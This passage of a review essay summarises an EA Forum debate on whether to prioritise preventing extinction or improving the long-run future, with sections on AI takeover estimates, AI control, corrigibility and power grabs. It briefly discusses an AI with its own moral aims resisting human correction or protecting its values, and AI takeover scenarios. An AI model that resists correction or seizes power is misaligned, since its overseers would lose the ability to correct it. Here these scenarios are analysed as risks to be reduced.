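These replies are mostly about the option to stop. Someone who expects a mediocre future would care more about the option to improve it. That option seems easier to keep, because people can improve a society without agreeing to end it, but they still need the will and the freedom to do so. Robi Rahman argued for survival first because some dangerous technologies will arrive soon and are most likely to kill us in their early years, which leaves time afterwards to improve the future. He also gave a counterargument, that superintelligent AI is the main such technology and the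 years when people invent it may be just as decisive for values. Stephen McAleese also trusted later generations only if there was no lock-in. Waiting is reasonable if there is no lock-in, but preventing lock-in is itself a way of improving the future.

### Allies and money

In Tremlett's symposium, OscarD pointed out that more people will want to prevent extinction than to change the long-run trajectory of civilisation. That makes preventing extinction easier, since it has more allies, but also less neglected. He asked which effect was larger.

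MacAskill thought neglectedness mattered more. As evidence that people want to survive, he argued that Americans should in principle be willing to pay a total of over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point risk of all dying together. In a population of roughly 340 million, that risk amounts to 340,000 expected deaths. The government values a statistical life at $10 million, which brings the total to $3.4 trillion.

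Christopher Clay objected in the symposium and then in a post, *The Value of a Statistical Life is not a good metric* (2025). Clay, who disclaimed any expertise, thought the value of a statistical life mainly lets agencies show that they have done enough about safety, and that governments apply it inconsistently. The US Department of Transportation values a life at $13.2 million, but the average fine for a workplace death is $12,000.

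The fine is a poor measure of what people would pay to stay alive, because it is only what an employer pays after someone dies. A commenter on Clay's post suggested a better comparison with Britain's health service, which will spend about $50,000 to give a patient another year of life, or roughly $3 million for a whole life. At that price the American total is still about $1 trillion. Clay is more persuasive about actual spending, since MacAskill himself did not expect governments to spend anything like these sums. He called the figure a measure of latent desire, which he expected to turn into action as the risks became more obvious. If that happens too late, preventing extinction will have been neglected when it mattered most.

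It is also unclear how neglected work on improving the future is. The voter OllieBase pointed out that nearly every political movement, including the Left, environmentalists and libertarians, wants to steer humanity in a better direction. Derek Shiller replied that these movements mostly assume the world will keep working as it has for the past fifty years, and that far fewer people are considering how to live with AGI once it is common. Tyler John described trajectory changes, cynically, as long-term power grabs by people with particular values. He thought the most neglected changes were those that would not redistribute power until the far future, because powerful people compete fiercely for power today but few of them compete for power that far ahead.

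MacAskill mostly replied to the worry about tractability by saying that nobody has tried very hard yet. He argued that when little work exists in a field, we should give some credence to it turning out to be fairly tractable, at least enough to justify finding out. A decade earlier he had been very sceptical about work on AI takeover, when there was almost nowhere to work or donate outside two small institutes, but research and new organisations proved him wrong. This is a fair reason to explore, though we can't infer from one field that became tractable how many others never did.

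### How likely extinction is

Greg Colbourn thought there was no time to explore. In the March 2025 symposium, he put the chance of artificial superintelligence (ASI) within five years at more than 70%, and the chance that it would kill us at about 90%. Together, these estimates imply at least about a 63% chance that we die within five years. Work on values might take decades to have an effect, and on this forecast we probably don't have that long.

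Other participants gave figures that look wildly different, but they were estimating different events.

| Who | What the figure covers | Chance this century |
|---|---|---|
| Colbourn | Misaligned ASI wipes out the biosphere, unless a global moratorium prevents it | About 90% |
| MacAskill | Earth-originating intelligent life passes a point of no return towards extinction | 1% to 5% |
| Moorhouse | Total extinction, with surviving AI counted as intelligent life | Well under 1% |

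In MacAskill's scenario, a catastrophe kills humans and most other mammals, no species capable of technology ever evolves again, and all life on Earth dies within about a billion years. Mogensen suggested that an engineered pandemic might be the main way this could happen. An AI takeover would not normally count, since the AI would survive. Colbourn counts it because he expects the AI to have no moral value, while MacAskill thinks an AI takeover would be at least 80% likely to leave many conscious AIs.

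If surviving AI counts as intelligent life, nearly all of Colbourn's 90% risk no longer counts as extinction. If only a takeover without conscious AIs counts as extinction, multiplying Colbourn's 90% chance of takeover by MacAskill's 20% chance of no conscious AIs gives a risk of 18%.

Colbourn's estimate is more fairly compared with the 20% risk in MacAskill's survival-times-value model, which includes takeovers that lead to worthless futures. His estimate is about 30 times the middle of MacAskill's range for extinction but only 4.5 times this broader risk, so differing definitions explain much of the 30-fold ratio. The two men still differ by 70 percentage points, mostly because they disagree about whether anyone can keep control of superintelligent AI. Moorhouse gave no comparable figure for takeover.

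Colbourn argued that nobody has shown that aligning such an AI is possible even in theory, and that a less intelligent species has never controlled a more intelligent one indefinitely. David Manheim thought humans could, with enough effort, control an AI only slightly more intelligent than themselves, but said they were not trying to limit AI systems in that way. John saw a "large minority chance" of successful alignment this century.

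John then offered Colbourn a toy model with a 90% chance of doom, in which the best futures are 1,000 times as good as the default one. He reasoned that preventing extinction multiplies the expected value of the world by 10 and securing the best future multiplies it by 100, so preventing extinction is the better choice only if it is 10 times as tractable.

John's arithmetic is wrong. If the default future is worth 1, a 10% chance of it is worth 0.1. Preventing extinction raises this to 1, which is indeed 10 times as much. A 10% chance of the best future is worth 100, which is 1,000 times the starting value. John compared the 10, a multiple of the starting value, with the 100, an absolute value. Preventing extinction must therefore be about 100 times as tractable as improving the future to be the better priority, or 111 times counting only the gains of 0.9 and 99.9.

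The correction strengthens John's argument only if one accepts his factor of 1,000, which he called "super arbitrary". With a factor of 10, the two gains are equal. Colbourn asked why preventing extinction now should mean losing the best futures for ever, and John pointed him to the argument in *Power Laws of Value*. When he set out the model, John had also said that if our descendants would by default achieve a thousandth of what they could, we can't leave it to them to optimise the future.

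Colbourn's position answers that better than the model suggests. He thinks a global halt to frontier AI development is our only reasonable hope. If he is right, most of the worlds that survive will be ones that stopped, and a halt would also postpone much of the lock-in that makes choosing good values urgent. John separately suggested that alignment may be either easy or hopeless, in which case extra work on it achieves little. This doesn't count against a halt, which could save lives even if alignment is hopeless.

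### Whether others would take our place

Preventing extinction may also matter less if someone else would use the resources we leave behind. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. If no species did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the cosmos at around 50%. If both chances are exactly 50%, our region would stay empty a quarter of the time. Preventing human extinction would then be worth 75% less than if no one would replace us, assuming the replacements would be as good as we would. MacAskill's point of no return already assumes that no other species rebuilds, so in that case only the chance of alien settlement applies, and the reduction is about half.

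Maxime Riché argued for a larger cut during the debate week. In *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* (2025), Riché estimates what share of the resources a spacefaring human civilisation would use would go to other civilisations if ours never existed. The best guess is 84%, based on simulations that Tristan Cook published in 2022, and a more conservative estimate, based on Finnveden's 2019 work, is 64%.

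These figures depend on an unusual assumption about how to make decisions. Under causal decision theory, we consider only what our own actions cause, while under evidential decision theory we consider everything our choice is evidence for, including what exact copies of us elsewhere in a vast universe will choose. Up to a point, copies of us are more common in universes with more civilisations, so counting their choices gives those universes more weight. If we count only our own effects, the universes that matter most are those where our descendants would have everything to themselves, and nobody would replace us there if we went extinct. Riché accepts that the hypothesis is mostly wrong under causal decision theory.

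Riché also assumes that other civilisations would create about as much value as ours from the same resources. With both assumptions, preventing extinction keeps only 16% of its value, or 36% under the conservative estimate. Neither reduction applies to a misaligned AI that spreads through space, since it would take the resources itself. Riché told the symposium that allowing such an AI to spread would be strongly negative.

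John found it plausible that aliens, if any are within reach, would use the resources. But he rejected the claim that they would be as good as us, because he can influence what humans do with the future but can't influence aliens. Riché answered that the claim is about expected value, not control, and that we know too little about how a civilisation's origins affect its far future to expect a significant difference between humans and aliens.

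MacAskill was more sympathetic, as the possibility of replacement had for some time made him favour trajectory change over preventing total extinction. He thought it could reduce the value of preventing extinction by a factor of ten at most, though, and Riché agreed. But he saw a difficulty in treating our civilisation as typical while also trying to improve it. If we could raise its value from V to V+, or let it fall to V−, it was unclear which of these values we should expect from aliens. He thought we should compare our prospects with those of a randomly chosen civilisation, and that we might reasonably find ours quite a bit better or worse.

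Riché replied that this is probably not a big problem if the possible values differ by less than 1%, though they might differ more for people with unusual control, such as those choosing the values of the first superintelligent AI. On that assumption, better-futures work by everyone else can gain at most about 1% of our civilisation's value. After the sixfold cut, removing a 3% extinction risk is worth about 0.5% of that value, and removing a 20% risk about 3%. Riché's argument therefore gives most people little reason to prefer better-futures work, unless they can steer the future more than Riché assumes.

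## What the choice changes for work on AI

Many people who put extinction first did so because they thought nobody knows how to improve the far future. Buck expressed a common view, that better-futures work matters more but is much less tractable. Another user, Linch, also gave tractability as the main reason in Tremlett's discussion thread. If they are right, the large numbers in MacAskill's model matter little for deciding what to do next.

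### Whether anyone knows how to improve the far future

David Manheim (2025) argued in *...but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* that we know where the main existential risks come from and know at least one way to reduce them, which is not to cause them. But if we assume survival, we face an open-ended set of futures that nobody has mapped. Most interventions would probably help in some of these futures and do harm in others, and we don't know how likely each one is. There is also no strong historical precedent for steering a complex civilisation over thousands of years.

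NunoSempere, a commenter, thought Manheim was overstating how well we understand the risks. The review paper Manheim cited says that human extinction would require events that are either historically very unlikely or unprecedented, which creates "deep uncertainty". Manheim answered that this passage concerns man-made threats, which are the critical ones. But those are the threats he wants to reduce, so the uncertainty affects his side too, and nobody can observe an extinction that a project prevented.

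Manheim also counted AI safety among the ways to reduce existential risk, although the debate's definitions put most of it under improving the future. Maxime Riché pointed this out in the comments and added that the same intervention can't have two different tractabilities. That doesn't follow, because one project can do a lot for one goal and little for another. A treaty against building superintelligent AI, for example, might greatly reduce the chance that we die while leaving our values as they are. But Riché is right that if alignment is tractable, so is some of the most important work on improving the future.

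Tyler John argued that we could, in principle, steer the far future. If we can build powerful AI agents with goals that we understand and that change only in predictable ways, those agents would be effectively immortal and have no natural competitors, so they would determine what happens in the part of the universe we can affect. We would then predictably shape the far future by choosing their goals. Derek Shiller argued more generally that earlier attempts to lock in a society's course failed because people drifted from the original goals and outside events intruded, but that better technology may let us design institutions that withstand both.

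Manheim replied that John's first step assumes a solution to the alignment problem. John suggested solving it by scaling up emulations of human brains or by building superintelligence from symbolic systems with strong guarantees. Even if one of these works, John's argument shows only that whoever builds the agents could shape the future. It is much weaker for a researcher or funder with no influence over the builders. Tremlett was also doubtful, writing in his discussion thread that he knew of no uncontroversial value to instil in a superintelligent AI that ordinary attempts to control it would not already include.

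NickLaing, who doubted that future-focused work has lasting effects, gave the most concrete evidence. Laing listed campaigns that did improve the future, including those for the abolition of slavery, women's suffrage, the ban on poison gas and free HIV treatment, and observed that they mostly worked by changing laws and norms in their own time. This supports MacAskill more than Laing may have intended, since several of MacAskill's proposals are for laws and norms that people could adopt now. But these examples can't show that such changes would last for millions of years.

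In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill cited a different track record. He pointed out that work on AI takeover and engineered pandemics had both seemed intractable a decade earlier, and he credited the change to scientific advances, research and new organisations. He also thought that better-futures work covers many distinct areas, which are unlikely to all be hopeless.

How reassuring this is depends on why an area might be hopeless. If each of ten areas independently had a 20% chance of proving tractable, the chance that at least one did would be 89%. If a shared obstacle blocked either all ten or none, the chance would stay at 20%. Manheim's objection, that we can't predict long-run effects, would be a shared obstacle.

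Zach Stein-Perlman's comment in the thread is harder for MacAskill to answer because it addresses the value of additional work. Stein-Perlman was optimistic about the very best research on increasing the future's value, but expected most of the work people would add to be confused or doomed, more so than in AI safety. This view is compatible with everything MacAskill says about track records, and it favours funding a few carefully chosen researchers over expanding the field quickly.

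### What people would do differently

During the symposium, the user Lizka asked what anyone would change about their work after settling the question. OscarD found it "surprisingly hard" to think of important examples. A wiser and more cautious transition to superintelligent AI would make extinction less likely and improve the futures in which we survive.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give reasons to expect more differences. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. If the past century had run ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. People would have to make decisions about weapons, political power, digital minds and space at a similar pace, and many of these decisions would be hard to reverse.

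One response is to solve alignment and leave everything else to the aligned AI. MikhailSamin took roughly this view in the discussion thread, arguing that an AI aligned with what we would want after full reflection would secure most of the possible value almost by definition. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait, such as how to govern nanotechnology. But other problems will arrive before AI can solve them, and some opportunities will close early. For example, the United States and China may each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power to a 20% chance of having all of it. They might therefore agree now to share power regardless of who builds superintelligence first, but once one of them has won, it no longer has that reason to share.

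The table sorts eight kinds of work by what they affect. AI takeover has its own column because, in the debate, preventing a takeover that the AI would survive counted as improving the future.

| Kind of work | Prevents total extinction? | Prevents AI takeover? | Improves survival in other ways? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Seldom | Yes | Yes, through the AI's values |
| AI control | Seldom | Yes | Mostly by buying time |
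| Preventing power grabs | Hardly | Somewhat | Yes |
| Moral status of digital minds | Hardly | Could help or hurt | Yes |
| Space governance | Hardly | Hardly | Yes |
| Tools for better reasoning | Indirectly | Indirectly | Yes |
| Biosecurity | Yes | Hardly | Perhaps, by protecting democracies |
| Asteroid defence | Yes | No | A little |

OscarD thought that AI control would look especially promising to someone who cares mainly about extinction. Control researchers try to make an AI unable to do harm even if it tries to, for instance by having other AI systems check its actions. OscarD's view makes sense if extinction means human extinction, but under the debate's wording, control prevents extinction only in the unusual case where an AI would otherwise kill us and leave no intelligent successor.

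In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill contrasts control with "corrigibility" (an AI accepts correction by humans) and "value-alignment" (it wants to do good). He thinks people who want a better future should put more weight on value-alignment than safety researchers otherwise would. Leaders will probably rely on AI advisers, and an adviser of good character could push back on selfish requests. If an AI takes over anyway, its values will determine what follows. It might turn everything into paperclips, or it might leave humans a flourishing society on Earth and use only the resources beyond the solar system.

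MacAskill would like AI to aim at whatever is actually good while remaining uncertain about what that is. An AI that reasons about morality in a slightly flawed way might correct itself, whereas one with slightly wrong values would probably protect them. But an AI with moral aims of its own may be less willing to let humans correct it, and MacAskill acknowledges that this trade-off with corrigibility could be major. The trade-off is probably where the choice matters most for technical research. He doubts that companies will build AI with its own moral aims, because they want models whose moral judgements are predictable and uncontroversial.

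### Power, digital minds and space

A small group could use AI to seize power by making AI systems loyal to particular leaders, hiding such loyalties in them, or keeping the most dangerous capabilities to itself. Forethought's essay recommends building AI that obeys the law and refuses to help with coups, using several suppliers for military AI, and making security strong enough to constrain even senior executives. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the danger of a human power grab to come before the danger of an AI takeover, because an AI could take over more easily with help from powerful people.

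Preventing power grabs can conflict with preventing AI takeover. A single project to build superintelligence would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would give a few people enormous power. MacAskill thinks such plans look worse once we consider the quality of the future as well as survival.

MacAskill's own toy model in *No Easy Eutopia* complicates this advice. It treats the future's value as the product of five independent factors that each average one half, so the average value is 1/32. If a single decision-maker instead settled all five equally well or equally badly, each factor would still average one half, but the average product would rise to 1/6, more than five times as much. MacAskill accepts that a single decision-maker could therefore be better, even one who does somewhat worse on each factor. But he warns that people who seek power may misjudge their own virtue,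 and that better arguments are more likely to win where people with different moral views share power. These warnings seem more persuasive than the model, which leaves out the possibility that a ruler will stop others from correcting mistakes.

Work on the moral status of digital minds counts mostly as improving the future rather than preventing extinction. MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, and he expects companies to train AI systems not to advocate for their own rights, because the companies profit from owning them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* discusses rights to own property, make contracts and sue humans. It also discusses a right to leave certain conditions permanently, since an owner could otherwise reload a saved copy of a mind that had objected. Such rights might make AI systems less inclined to seize power by force, but might also give them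 power legally. Concern for AI welfare could also rule out some alignment methods.

Forethought's essay suggests modest steps for now. Other AI companies could follow Anthropic in hiring staff to work on AI welfare, and governments and companies could mention digital welfare in their policy statements, even if only vaguely at first. MacAskill also wants people to start discussing the economic and political rights of AI systems, because the discussion so far has mostly been about whether they are conscious and how to protect their welfare.

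Space governance is also part of improving the future, and there may be little time to influence it. Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so a country or company that claimed resources elsewhere in the solar system first could dominate everyone else without fighting. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new space agreements by around 2027, and the last significant one has lasted almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. They suggest a clause that would permit missions beyond the solar system only with a high degree of international consensus. Diplomats might accept it because the issue gets so little attention. Adding the clause seems to require little effort, but a country with a large technological lead might ignore it.

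Tools for better reasoning serve both aims, since they could help leaders notice an approaching catastrophe or a moral mistake. MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to build AI fact-checkers, forecasters and policy advisers early, and governments to let their staff use them. In an experiment they cite, brief conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. People could use the same persuasive ability to spread falsehoods, so these tools will do little good unless users have sound reasons to trust them.

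In biosecurity, the choice affects which pandemics deserve the most attention. Someone focused on extinction would prioritize pathogens that could kill everyone. MacAskill argues in the Forethought essay that smaller catastrophes, which are far more likely, could also damage the long-run future by destroying democracies and leaving survivors less trusting and open-minded. OscarD guessed in the symposium that a pandemic's effect on future values would be roughly neutral, because frightened survivors might cooperate more to prevent another. He was more confident that work on asteroids and supervolcanoes loses priority if preventing extinction matters less.

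### Projects that serve both aims

A contributor to the EA Forum's topic page for the event thought that some activities improve the future without doing much to prevent extinction, but that these have less leverage than work that does both. In the discussion thread, Peter Wildeford made the related point that much ordinary policy work on global catastrophes addresses many threats besides extinction.

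John's own choices also fit this view. He voted 36% disagree and thought that better futures had far higher expected value, but he told the symposium that in practice he spent more resources on reducing extinction risk, partly because "I'd really prefer not to die in my 30s". Another reason he gave elsewhere in the discussion was that people can do a lot to make AI safer, through governance if nothing else.

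In a comment on the topic page, the user jackva doubted that the debate was worth having. Jackva argued that few interventions can be predictably sorted into those that prevent extinction and those that improve the future, so settling the question would have no clear benefit. Jackva added that publicly weighing extinction against other losses could make effective altruists look out of touch and alienate allies, at a time when wider support for reducing existential risk would serve both aims.

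Tremlett replied that he had designed the week for discussion within the community, not as outreach, and hoped it might change some people's priorities. He was unsure that the distinction between preventing extinction and improving the future separates so few interventions, and suspected that Forethought would disagree. He added that AI safety may cover a vast range of problems, so the distinction could help people choose a career or a grant. jackva replied that hardly anyone in wider philanthropy chooses projects this way, and that the longtermist priorities people already agree on lack money.

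jackva seems right about most existing projects but wrong about some important exceptions. Space governance, research on digital minds, and value-alignment within AI safety clearly gain from a focus on better futures. A donor who funds none of these could reasonably ignore the debate. jackva and Tremlett relied on their experience of different audiences to judge the risk of losing allies, and neither offered evidence of how outsiders had reacted to the week.

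### Since the debate

Bentham's Bulldog estimated that only around ten people are specifically trying to make near-best futures more likely, while noting that other people's work often helps too.

Forethought planned to expand. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gave a 2026 budget of $4.1 million for about 13 full-time staff, or $5.1 million for about 16. Forethought asked donors for $3.9 million to fund the larger plan until June 2027, and the donor advisers Longview and Coefficient Giving recommended it. The proposed work included research on the character of AI systems, help for technical researchers who want to detect secret loyalties, and a study of whether deals with AI could reduce the risk of takeover. Forethought also planned to explore space governance with the philosopher Toby Ord. Much of this agenda would help keep humans in control as well as improve what they do with that control.

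The EA Forum returned to the quality of the future from 23 to 29 March 2026, with a debate on the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals." *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic* (Tremlett, 2026) started from a broader version about "other sentient beings", which had come third in a vote among users. A week later, *AGI & Animals Debate Week* (Tremlett, 2026) narrowed it to animals and added "probably", meaning a likelihood of 70%, but the final statement left that word out. Voters had to decide whether aligning AI with human wishes would be enough for animals, but no longer whether an AI civilisation counts as survival. Anyone who thought alignment would not be enough had a reason to support work on how AI systems treat animals.
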